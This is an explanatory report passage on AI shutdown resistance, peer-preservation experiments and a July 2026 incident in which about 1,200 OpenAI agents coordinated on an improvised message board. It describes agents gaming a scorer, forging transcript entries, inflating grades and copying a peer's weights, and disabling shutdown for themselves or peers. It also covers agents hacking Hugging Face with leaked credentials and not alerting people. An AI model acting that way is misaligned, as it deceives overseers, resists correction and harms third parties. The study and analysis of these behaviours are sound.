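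Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suspected in 2025 that the models did not know which instruction took priority. They built a similar test and ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next step after the notice was to request another problem, which would trigger the shutdown. Runs in which the model first tried to save its answers therefore counted as non-compliant, so the 7 percent compliance rate in the first row below does not mean that 93 percent of runs involved sabotage.

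| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown before the notice | 7 percent |
| In advance, that a shutdown notice might come and it must comply | 84 percent |
| That shutdown outranked all other instructions, and how to comply | 100 percent |
| The same, and that they would wipe the model and install a newer one | 100 percent |
| Nothing in advance, but the notice came after it had submitted its answers | 100 percent |

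OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each. When a model complies in every one of 1,000 runs, its true rate of resistance in that setting is probably below about 0.3 percent.

The last row is the most useful control. If the models had valued staying on for its own sake, they should have resisted after the task as well as during it. Gemini's written reasoning suggests another source of confusion. It mentioned the possibility that the notice was part of the challenge in a third of the runs where Gemini received no warning and failed to comply, and in 89 percent of the smaller number of failures after a warning.

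Palisade's researchers accepted ambiguity and survival behavior as possible causes, but said that these "can't be the whole explanation." Their own clearer prompts had not removed resistance entirely. When the DeepMind team tried Palisade's prompts, they worked less well than the team's own, which also told the model how to shut itself down.

A model that obeys a clear order to shut down may still have worked out that staying on would help with its task, but given the order more weight. This matters for safety because nobody can write an order in advance against every action that might help with a task. But if a model stops resisting once the user explains which instruction comes first, its earlier resistance is only weak evidence of an aim that competes with the user's.

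Thorstad adds that most of the resistance came from one of the 13 models, and that the test involved a single task in which resisting did no significant harm. His reading is fair for the versions with a clear instruction, but in the version without one, the three most capable models often resisted.

### Lessons from ape-language research

Summerfield and colleagues argue more broadly that research on scheming (the covert, strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want) has repeated mistakes from the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers believed they were teaching apes human language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe first saw a swan and signed "water bird", observers took this as a new phrase for a new thing, without calculating how often such a combination might occur by chance.

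The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded his chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that trainers had been cueing Nim without realizing it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs that repeatedly asked for an orange, with little or no grammar. Nim might only have learned that signing a lot brought food.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in work on AI: striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theories and language that assumes intentions. They suggest changing the cover story of an experiment. Nobody would worry if a model wavered between two desserts after being told to recommend one and also told that the other is better. A model that wavers between finishing its math and shutting down may be doing the same thing in a more alarming setting. The researchers want better experiments because they take the risk of scheming seriously, and they don't claim that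 AI systems cannot scheme.

These criticisms apply to some studies more than others. Palisade reported rates for many models and compared different wordings, so its result is more than an anecdote, but its experiment lacked a harmless cover story. The DeepMind team partly filled this gap by moving the shutdown to the end of the task, so that it no longer conflicted with finishing the task.

Researchers can also hide the test inside ordinary work. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's alignment research code, with opportunities to pursue instrumental goals. The models did not scheme unprompted, and they seldom suspected a test. They sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage when the prompt encouraged agency or gave them a hidden goal.

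*Testing Scheming Drivers on Instrumental Convergence Evals*, a study of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, found that phrases urging long-term thinking and agency had opposite effects depending on the rest of the prompt. The effect of such encouragement is therefore hard to predict, and a rate measured with one prompt reflects both the model and that prompt.

### Protecting another model

In 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, led by Dawn Song, tested whether a model would protect another model. Their paper, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, covers eight models: GPT-5.2, two Gemini 3 models, two Claude 4.5 models and three from Chinese developers. Each acted as a "critic" at a fictional AI company, OpenBrain, where it had to evaluate another model, its "peer," or manage the server that held the peer's weights.

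| Task | What honest work would lead to | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the peer's work | A low grade and the peer's shutdown | Inflated grades |
| Grade it with access to the shutdown settings | The same | Disabled shutdown |
| Grade it with and without monitoring | The same | Honest conduct only under monitoring |
| Move or delete files on a server | Loss of the peer's weights | Weights copied to another server |

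The critic had no instruction to protect the peer. It read about their past work together in a company file or a summary in its memory. This history described the peer as cooperative (with a trust score of 9.5 out of 10), neutral (5.2) or uncooperative (2.1).

All the models protected their peers to some degree, even uncooperative peers, but they protected cooperative peers more. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a cooperative peer in 99.7 percent of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97 percent of trials. These are the highest figures, not averages across models or tasks.

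Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly. It refused tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown, called them unethical and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. People can respond to an open refusal much more easily than to a false grade, but a refusal still interferes with a shutdown they ordered.

Song told Kahn that her prompts, unlike those in the earlier blackmail studies, did not stress the importance of the assigned goal. This addresses DeepMind's March 2026 criticism but not the objection that the scenario invites role-play, since a file about a trusted partner facing deletion is itself a strong cue. Her team also ran the weight-copying scenarios, with the same story, in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, realistic tools that companies use to build agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro still copied the weights frequently.

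### What a known peer does to a model's own conduct

Song's team also tested whether knowing about a peer changed how a model treated its own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in an average of 31 percent of trials when a peer was present and 1 percent when there was none. Most of the other models shifted in the same direction. Gemini 3 Flash wrote in its reasoning that its peer would "lose its partner" if it went offline.

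This experiment comes closer than any of the single-model tests to measuring how agents affect each other's aims. Adding another agent to the scene made self-protection much more common, but it also added a history, a trust score and a relationship that a shutdown would end. To separate these effects, researchers could give the model an equally detailed history with a human colleague. If its resistance to its own shutdown rose just as much, the cause would be the relationship rather than the fact that the partner was an AI.

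### What happened when others repeated the experiment

An independent replication tested five of the models, with 50 trials for each combination of model, scenario and type of peer. In most scenarios, the models again protected cooperative peers more than uncooperative ones. With 50 trials, a measured rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the replication is stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

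The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 points of the original figures, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Song's team then reran its own unchanged setup on Gemini 3 Flash and also got results that differed from the published ones. Google may have changed the model in the meantime, though the amount of reasoning the model did also affected its results. Either way, the 99.7 percent figure describes Gemini 3 Flash only at one time and in one scenario.

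The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. Across four models, the rates of protection for the human and the AI peer did not differ significantly. The original researchers had offered two explanations, quoted in Fortune (2026): a general reluctance to harm other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity." Solidarity should favor AI systems over people, so the result supports general reluctance. It does not rule out role-play, because stories about loyal colleagues are at least as common as stories about loyal machines.

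Other results make a single explanation harder to find. More reasoning increased peer protection in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. Larger Qwen3.5 models generally protected peers less than smaller ones did, whereas the most capable models in Palisade's test resisted shutdown most.

### Where the disposition comes from

Song said that her team did not know why the models behaved this way. Her team's possible explanations included role-play, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training and a genuine preference for preservation. Kahn points to Anthropic's constitution, a document the company uses in training, as a possible influence on Claude. In it, Anthropic tells Claude that it will try to preserve the weights of retired models, but does not tell Claude to protect other models.

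The replication measured the behavior at several stages in the training of OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose developers publish intermediate versions. The combined rate of the four behaviors was 16.3 percent after the first stage of fine-tuning, 17.5 percent after the second and 15.1 percent in the final model. The base model could not use tools, so the researchers could not test it.

The mix of behaviors changed more than their total. The rate of copying the peer's weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 percent, while that of behaving honestly only under monitoring rose from 0.7 to 5.0 percent. A developer who tested only for copied weights would have concluded that training had largely solved the problem.

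### When one agent supervises another

Companies increasingly have one agent check another's work, and these checks could be unreliable if agents protect each other. Suppose a supervising agent hides 30 percent of the failures it sees, and people recheck a random 10 percent of its reports. People would then learn of 73 percent of those failures (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1). The other 27 percent would take longer to detect, even if people could fix them quickly once they knew.

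Song recommends monitoring models' written reasoning. In her experiments, the researchers told models that nobody would monitor their scratch pad, and some models wrote plans there to protect a peer. But written reasoning is incomplete. Summerfield and colleagues cite tests in which models changed their answers after receiving a hint and often did not mention the hint. Rechecking a sample of grades against the original work is slower, but it does not depend on what the supervising agent writes about itself.

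### Reading about a peer is not the same as talking to one

The peer experiments clearly answer two of the four questions about goals. The models acted to preserve another AI system, and they did so at the expense of their assigned objective, which was to grade honestly or handle files correctly. Neither the agents that planned for Lux nor the negotiators that took their partner's side did both.

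No prompt asked for this aim, so it most likely came from a disposition in the weights, triggered by the documents in the scenario. Every run uses the same weights, so the disposition is present each time, but the trials ended too early to show whether a model that had saved a peer would continue to protect it.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes the behavior as an "unassigned" goal that overrides the user's. That description fits the models' behavior within a trial, but it would be too strong if it suggested that they kept this goal from one task to the next.

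The critic and its peer also exchanged no messages about their shared past, which the researchers wrote and put in a file. The experiments therefore show that text about another agent can change what a model does about its own shutdown or the other agent's, but not that models acquire goals about shutdown by communicating. Some of the OpenAI agents of July 2026 gave up their own runs after exchanging messages, but there was no comparison group.

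A direct test of whether communication leads models to protect each other would need three groups. In the first, two agents would work together for several hours and write to each other, and one would then grade the other. In the second, the grader would read only a neutral summary of the same work. In the third, the grader would know nothing about its peer. If graders in the first group protected their peers more than graders in the second, the messages would account for the difference.

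The researchers could then clear the graders' context, keep their saved notes and give them an unrelated task with another chance to protect the same peer. If the graders no longer protected it, their earlier protection would be a disposition that conversation can trigger. If they still protected it because of something an agent had written down, communication would have produced a lasting goal about another AI system's future.

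## What 1,200 OpenAI agents did on a shared message board in July 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, a large group of agents wrote to each other for five days without permission. About 1,200 of them shared an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These agents exchanged messages, whereas the models in the peer-preservation experiments read about another agent in a file that researchers had written. Nobody designed the July events as an experiment, but the agents left a long record of their messages and written reasoning.

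Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI published its own technical report, which also covers the security failures and the models' training.

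Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their own account says the period formally started on 26 June, but nearly everything they read dates from 7 July or later. OpenAI drew on their findings for its own report, so agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it would be if the investigations had been separate.

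### A test that many agents could not pass

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a target program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to break in and retrieve a "flag," a string of characters that proves it succeeded. Under the instructions, agents could use only that flaw, and any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets that let them run for days. It meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. It also switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability.

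Many of the tasks were impossible as set. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the specified flaw offers no way in for 30 to 40 percent of the targets. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent. This figure may be lower because models passed some impossible tasks by cheating. The unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Task for task, an unsolved one was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

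(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which is publicly available. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason more were more likely to end up on the board, which makes sense, since an agent that gives up early has no reason to look for help.

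Within hours of meeting on the board, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. According to Wijk and colleagues, they could have submitted it and passed, because OpenAI's scorer, the program that decided whether they had succeeded, did not check how they got the flag. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts. They called an agent "poisoned" if its transcript already showed the flag, because they expected the scorer to fail that agent whatever it did next. Most of the work on the board over the following days was an attempt to get past the transcript check they expected.

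### From one request for help to 70,000 messages

The agents installed software from an internal package store, Artifactory, where they could see traces of each other's activity. One agent, which named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, concluded that the flaw it was supposed to use could not work. It found that it could leave text in the store for others to read, and late on 8 July it started a message board there with a request for ideas. Other agents had opened a board about five hours earlier, but this one soon became much busier.

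Three hours after the request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board." PHASEONE10841 apparently didn't realize it had prompted the others, and thought many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues sorted most of the messages by form. Agents shared information or ideas in about 37,000, asked questions or made requests in 19,000, reported results in nearly 7,000 and coordinated work in just under 4,000. Most of the shared ideas were ways to cheat. Some agents with identical tasks also broke the rules by working together on the intended solution.

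Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were 6 percent of them. The investigators studied only agents that used the board, so their findings are weak evidence about the large majority that did not.

### How the agents organized the work

About ten hours after the first post, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger remaining budget. It chose a similar name, part of which OpenAI redacted, and became the board's main coordinator. In its reasoning, it complained of "too many duplicate efforts," and it divided the work into three projects: replacing the target programs with easier ones, altering the records that the scorer might read, and interfering with the grading itself.

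The coordinator sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent nearly 20 percent of the board's assignments on 9 July and about 5 percent by 11 July, as other coordinators became active. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments, and 9 of 30 agents chosen at random had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. It was therefore influential, but most agents worked without its orders.

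Agents also developed rules to avoid undoing each other's work. They named an "owner" for a shared resource, posted HOLD to ask others to leave it alone and posted VETO to block a proposal. In one case, a file disappeared from the store and its owner did not respond. A teammate had a copy, but only the owner was supposed to put files there. The teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown and replaced the file when no one vetoed. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate.

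These rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody replied. Another found that someone had changed its team's files despite its HOLD, and suspected recklessness or malice.

On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then began signing important messages. A signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key, which lets anyone check that later messages come from the same signer. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. The signatures could not prove that the first agent to claim a name was entitled to it, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

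Other conventions spread more slowly. An agent set up a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody wrote to it. Hours later, another agent set one up, apparently independently, because the main list of messages had become too long. This second mailbox received messages, and a later agent explicitly copied the idea for the same reason. Unlike the words in the naming game, which are interchangeable, mailboxes solved a practical problem.

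Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone, but they find it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. For example, the agents wasted effort trying to predict when their machines would reset. One agent saw a pattern in a handful of resets and told a team to prepare for the next one, which did not come when predicted.

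### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack grew out of another request by PHASEONE10841. On 9 July, it came across a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that held records of another model's attempts at a similar test, and it asked on the board for login credentials. The next morning, an agent called 38148c found working credentials that people had left exposed online and posted them. Wijk and colleagues mention two credentials, while OpenAI counts 14. Early on 11 July, 38148c got a Hugging Face server to release data it should have kept private. By that afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines.

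When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90 percent of them soon took part. During the afternoon, about 60 percent of the board's messages and files concerned the attack. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents found little that helped them get past the scorer. The coordinator had hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test's target programs, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues could not determine why. All 11 of the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

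### The reasons the agents gave

To find out why agents joined the attack, Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, between about 8 and 9 a.m. on 11 July. The model tagged every reason it detected, so one agent could have several.

| Reason detected in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
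| A solution to the agent's task, or records of other runs from a private dataset | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials more generally | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the agent's target program | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group or reciprocity | 21 |

The agents had an average of 3.7 reasons each. The model picked one main reason for each agent. For about 60 percent, it was to understand the scorer or get its source code, and for about 30 percent, it was to get solutions or other agents' records.

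Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help. The first agent to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that old records might contain something new, and that with its large budget it could "help broader ecosystem."

OpenAI instead says the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online, and classes this as reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. Fortune (2026) had also reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test. The two explanations overlap, because an agent might want another run's records both for a solution and for clues about grading. But interest in the scorer explains the agents' behavior better. They already knew how to produce the flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so a stolen answer would have helped them little.

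Under either explanation, the attack began with the test OpenAI had set, although the agents abandoned the test's purpose. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks." None of the reasons in the table concerns an agent's own survival, but Wijk and colleagues did not look specifically for that motive in any of the 12 searches they ran across all the transcripts.

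### How far to trust the motive tags

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to inspect the tags in detail. Most transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for most of their analysis. They found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine diagnostics, and Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. They noticed no deliberate lies by Sol but could not rule them out.

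This bias could make the agents seem more generous or less deceptive than they were. The interest in the scorer is probably real, because even if a quarter of those tags were wrong, about 73 of the 100 agents would still have had that motive. The order of the top two reasons is much less certain, because one group had 97 agents and the other had 89, so a few mistakes could reverse it.

Even a correct tag would describe only what an agent wrote, which may not be all of its reasoning. Wijk and colleagues could not rerun the internal model to see whether the same aims reappeared, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

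### Agents that gave up their own runs

Agents could answer some questions about the scorer only by risking their own tasks. Grading began after an agent submitted its work and stopped running, so no agent could watch it happen. Agent 49903 suggested leaving behind a program that would report back to the board. If the program malfunctioned, it might disrupt the grading and cause the agent that left it to fail. That agent would not see the results either way. Several agents near the end of their budgets tried it, and a few of the programs reported back.

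Other experiments were more dangerous. Some agents tried to disable their own target programs, knowing that they would almost certainly fail their tasks if the experiment failed. Another agent volunteered for a test that could crash its machine. When it had not reported back after about ten minutes, the others concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

The coordinator assigned some agents to recruit volunteers, who sometimes came under pressure. One agent had permission to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath." Another promised to disable its target but then tried to postpone the experiment by two hours. A fellow agent told it that it had nothing to lose because it was poisoned, and that the result could save hundreds of others, and added, "please honor commit." The reluctant agent wrote that its gut was against giving up its remaining budget,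 but that fairness and the benefit to the others favored going ahead. It decided to proceed, but Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it did.

The agents believed they lost little by making these sacrifices. Poisoned agents thought their chance of success was close to zero, so their tasks gave them little reason to keep running. One that still had a very large budget wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." They were probably wrong about their chances. A poisoned agent already had a flag that the scorer would apparently have accepted, so it could have passed if it had submitted the flag instead of crashing first.

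A low chance of success explains why the agents gave up little by helping, but not why they helped at all. Many shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues saw few explicit trades and no sign of agents deliberately using others' work without contributing. The agents may have helped because OpenAI trains its models to collaborate through an official tool. They may also have treated requests on the board as instructions. Before an experiment, one agent remarked, "We should obey collective," which both explanations would account for.

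Agent 49903, which had proposed the reporting programs, made a different choice when its own task was at stake. It had a more ambitious version of the experiment ready. But it was more than 90 percent confident in the flag it already had, so the experiment could help only in the remaining cases, which it put at under 5 percent. It put the risk to its task at perhaps more than 20 percent. It deleted the experiment minutes before submitting.

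### Few refusals and no warnings to people

Agents often recognized that they were exceeding their instructions. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra," one wrote. Wijk and colleagues checked 10 to 30 transcripts and found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the intended task.

A few agents refused to take part in some or all of the activity. One judged it malicious and refused entirely. Another kept using credentials it had no right to, but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk. When an agent proposed emailing a real researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, meaning manipulation of a person to get into a system, and the first agent obeyed. The vetoing agent had the same name, 38148c, as the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials,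 so objecting to one tactic did not imply objecting to the attack.

More often, agents noted the problem and carried on. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agent treated its peers' participation as a reason to join in, which shows how communication can weaken a rule without changing any agent's final goal.

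A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents, less than half a percent, that considered alerting a person to the hacking or cheating. None of them went on to do it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, others saw no way to reach anyone, and some raised the problem on the message board instead. The lack of an obvious way to report is a weak excuse, because the agents put great effort into getting around other obstacles but did not look for a way to report.

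At least 20 percent of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7 percent produced false entries in theirs. As far as Wijk and colleagues could see, these entries were all small tests. The agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer and showed only rare, weak signs of intending to deceive people. OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the false entries Wijk and colleagues found in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, unless the graders and monitors use different records.

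### How the aim passed from run to run

The future coordinator introduced itself on 9 July. PHASEONE10841 saw that the new agent had a larger budget and could take over its research, and posted a file of its findings and unfinished projects. The new agent called PHASEONE10841 its predecessor and decided not to repeat checks that the file showed as done. It soon began assigning work to other agents.

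Both agents had the same assigned task, so the newcomer already knew that it should pass the test. The file gave it a set of plans, and PHASEONE10841 also told it that the scorer was strict about how agents got their flags. The coordinator then directed agents with many different tasks toward getting around this supposed check. An instrumental goal from one run, and the mistake behind it, therefore continued to guide other runs. The first agent was still active that afternoon, so the handover took place between overlapping runs.

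The board also preserved information that individual agents lost. When a machine reset, the agent's memory returned to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent found messages it did not remember sending.

Deleting a board did not stop agents from making another. In June, agents exchanged messages through Artifactory. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced Artifactory with a fresh copy, which erased the board, according to Wijk and colleagues. By 8 July, agents were communicating through the new copy. They could not have learned to do this from the deleted messages, so either the idea came from the models' weights or the agents came up with it again.

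OpenAI's evidence suggests that the behavior came from the agents' weights. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company traced the behavior back to its research environment more than two months before the attack. In May, an agent in training could not get a file it needed and left a note asking others to "upload if found!" OpenAI says that agents in some training runs used such improvised channels even when their official collaboration tool was off, and that training reinforced the behavior. In one run that contributed to the internal model, unauthorized messages became no more common overall, but serious cases, such as sharing restricted data, rose sharply.

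Wijk and colleagues were not asked to investigate how the behavior arose in training, so this explanation depends on OpenAI's own review. Alternatively, any capable agent stuck on an impossible task might have tried the same thing. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving the same tasks and shared store to a model whose training never included improvised boards.

The board outlasted the agents that built it. After 13 July, another group of agents rediscovered it and adopted the first group's method of signing messages. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory. They used these to regain administrator access, which did not require having the earlier agents' goals.

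## Did the July 2026 agents have goals of their own?

The 1,200 agents on the message board wrote down their reasoning as they worked. People who agree on what the agents did still disagree about what, if anything, the agents wanted. Some see software trying to get a passing score, while others see a group that had begun to work for itself. The models may instead have been repeating teamwork they had learned in training, or playing a part they had picked up from the board. Several of these explanations could fit the same agent, but they predict different behavior once there is no test left to pass.

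### Software that follows its incentives

In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), Glyn Moody calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines and obscures more important issues. He does not dismiss the incidents, since the same article covers researchers' growing calls to slow AI development. But "rogue" suggests an agent that has abandoned its purpose, and the July agents were focused on passing their test.

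An essayist in Social Europe argues that agents can organize themselves without being conscious or having hostile intentions. In the essayist's account, the agents had tasks to finish, found a gap between what OpenAI intended and what the test rewarded, and explored it. The essayist compares them to schools that teach to the test and companies that sacrifice long-term objectives to meet quarterly targets, and cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes a worse guide to what people care about once they reward the measure itself.

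This explanation assumes very little and fits the motives that the investigators detected, since nearly all the agents that joined the attack showed interest in the scorer. But the word "incentive" is loose, because the agents had nothing to gain from passing. The July runs were an evaluation, which measures a model and ordinarily doesn't change its weights. Whatever drove the agents toward the score came from the prompt or from earlier training, in which high scores did change the weights. Incentives in that training can explain how the models became disposed to pursue high scores.

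Krishnan (2026), in *How to control an agent swarm*, points out that the facts fit many different accounts. The agents could be compared to an ant colony, students in a blind exam or prisoners planning an escape. His simplest explanation is that the models ran without their usual guardrails, are gullible and so swayed by each other's messages, and look for unsanctioned ways to get a reward. Their gullibility helps explain how quickly all the other agents adopted one agent's plan.

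Krishnan also reports OpenAI's finding that adding ChatGPT's normal production software and system prompt made the models more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside the task. He correctly adds that this doesn't show whether the agents still wanted to break in, but an aim that nearly disappears in the ordinary setup is at least not very persistent. Gemini's resistance to shutdown similarly disappeared when researchers gave clearer instructions. The comparison is imperfect because the July agents ignored an already clear instruction to use only the specified flaw.

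### Models that want high scores

Paul Christiano, who co-invented the training method that made ChatGPT possible, does describe AI models as wanting things. In the Hinton Lectures of November 2026, he argued that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, according to the summary that the careers organization 80,000 Hours published with the lectures. When developers penalize cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

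In July, the agents' mistaken belief in a strict checker was enough to turn a simple cheat into days of research on forging transcripts and swapping target programs. An agent with an impossible task could have honestly reported that the flaw led nowhere, but the expected penalty mostly changed how the agents cheated.

Christiano defines an AI takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and making the decisions, while people who want to stop them cannot. He thinks that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would make the odds of a takeover roughly even, though he stresses that any such number is subjective. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, the July incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, differing mainly in that the agents did not see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over fully.

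The record largely supports the claim about people. Agents often planned around automated checks, such as a scanner that rejected files containing stolen credentials, but Wijk and colleagues found only weak signs of agents evading humans. In one of the clearest cases, an agent considered keeping a method off the board "to avoid swarm and service patch," which may mean it expected heavy use to lead someone to fix the flaw. Another agent chose a stolen login because the account looked established and seemed more likely to get a request approved. The agents also forged commands in their transcripts but left their written reasoning unaltered, so a reader could see them announce each forgery. A group trying to hide from human investigators would be very unlikely to leave that reasoning in place.

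Techdirt describes an agent that went further while the UK AI Security Institute was testing it. The agent invented several identities to persuade a real person to accept malicious code into a public software project. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It was treating people as obstacles, on a small scale. So the first of Christiano's missing escalations may happen without a new kind of goal, if a person stands in the way of an agent's task. Neither case shows anything resembling an ambition to take control.

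### How far toward a takeover

Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, expressed more alarm on her own than in her team's report. Shortly after its publication, she wrote that the incident felt "more than 50%" of the way from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Earlier cases typically involved a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents worked on projects that outlasted individual runs, and tried to hide the evidence.

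She then clarified that her route to a takeover starts inside the AI company. Another jump of similar size in scale, cooperation, ambition, time horizon and deceptiveness could lead agents to maintain a hidden operation on the company's own computers, and she expected leading models to be capable of this first step within six months. The agents might then draw newer models into the group and try to align them with the group's interests.

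"More than 50%" is a judgment about severity, because there is no agreed scale from a cheated test to a takeover. The jump in scale came partly from OpenAI launching tens of thousands of agents at once, and the jump in cooperation probably came partly from training. The longer time horizon is stronger evidence, since nobody assigned the agents a project lasting several days.

But all these changes concern how effectively the agents pursued a goal, and a takeover also requires a different goal. A thousand agents with the goal of passing a test might behave for days like a thousand with the goal of controlling a company, because both groups would look for credentials and access. Their behavior would differ once they could pass the test. Cotra concedes that the July agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky or to play a long game, though she thinks they easily could have if they had been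 focused on fooling people. In another episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, her fellow investigator Greenblatt and Dwarkesh Patel debated at length whether this kind of cheating would carry over to superintelligent systems.

After 13 July, agents running on newer models gained full administrative access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, Patel considers it possible but unlikely that they could have copied their own weights or set up a hidden operation there, and thinks they probably did neither. Cotra's impression from OpenAI's report is that they acted conspicuously and OpenAI soon shut them down. Agents planning to stay would have had good reason to avoid notice, which suggests that these had no such plan. But no outside investigator has examined those runs, so this is weak evidence about the agents' goals.

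### Learned teamwork, or a part to play

OpenAI trains its models to collaborate. According to Patel's summary of the company's report, the purpose was to produce a persistent, cooperative model that could attempt mathematical proofs that had gone unsolved for decades. A model trained this way may respond to a request on an improvised board much as it would to one from an official teammate.

This would explain why agents so readily joined projects without asking what they would gain. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face had arrived recently and found the attack already under way. Patel compared them to people who come across a riot and decide to flip a bus too, and Cotra agreed that it was a little like that. The share of active agents taking part rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent after one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's server.

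The agents may also have been acting out a familiar kind of story, in which they were members of a secret network. Before their third visit to OpenAI, the investigators did not know how much of the talk of holds and vetoes was functional and how much was "some sort of weird play-acting," as Cotra put it. They settled the question by tracing individual projects from one agent to the next. The first programs that agents left behind to watch the scorer reported only that something had read the flag file. Two days later, after about a dozen agents had offered suggestions or code, one program sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer, and later agents used it to aim their own programs. Pretense alone would not have built up results like this. But a model playing a part can still do real work, so the finding doesn't show why the agents did this work.

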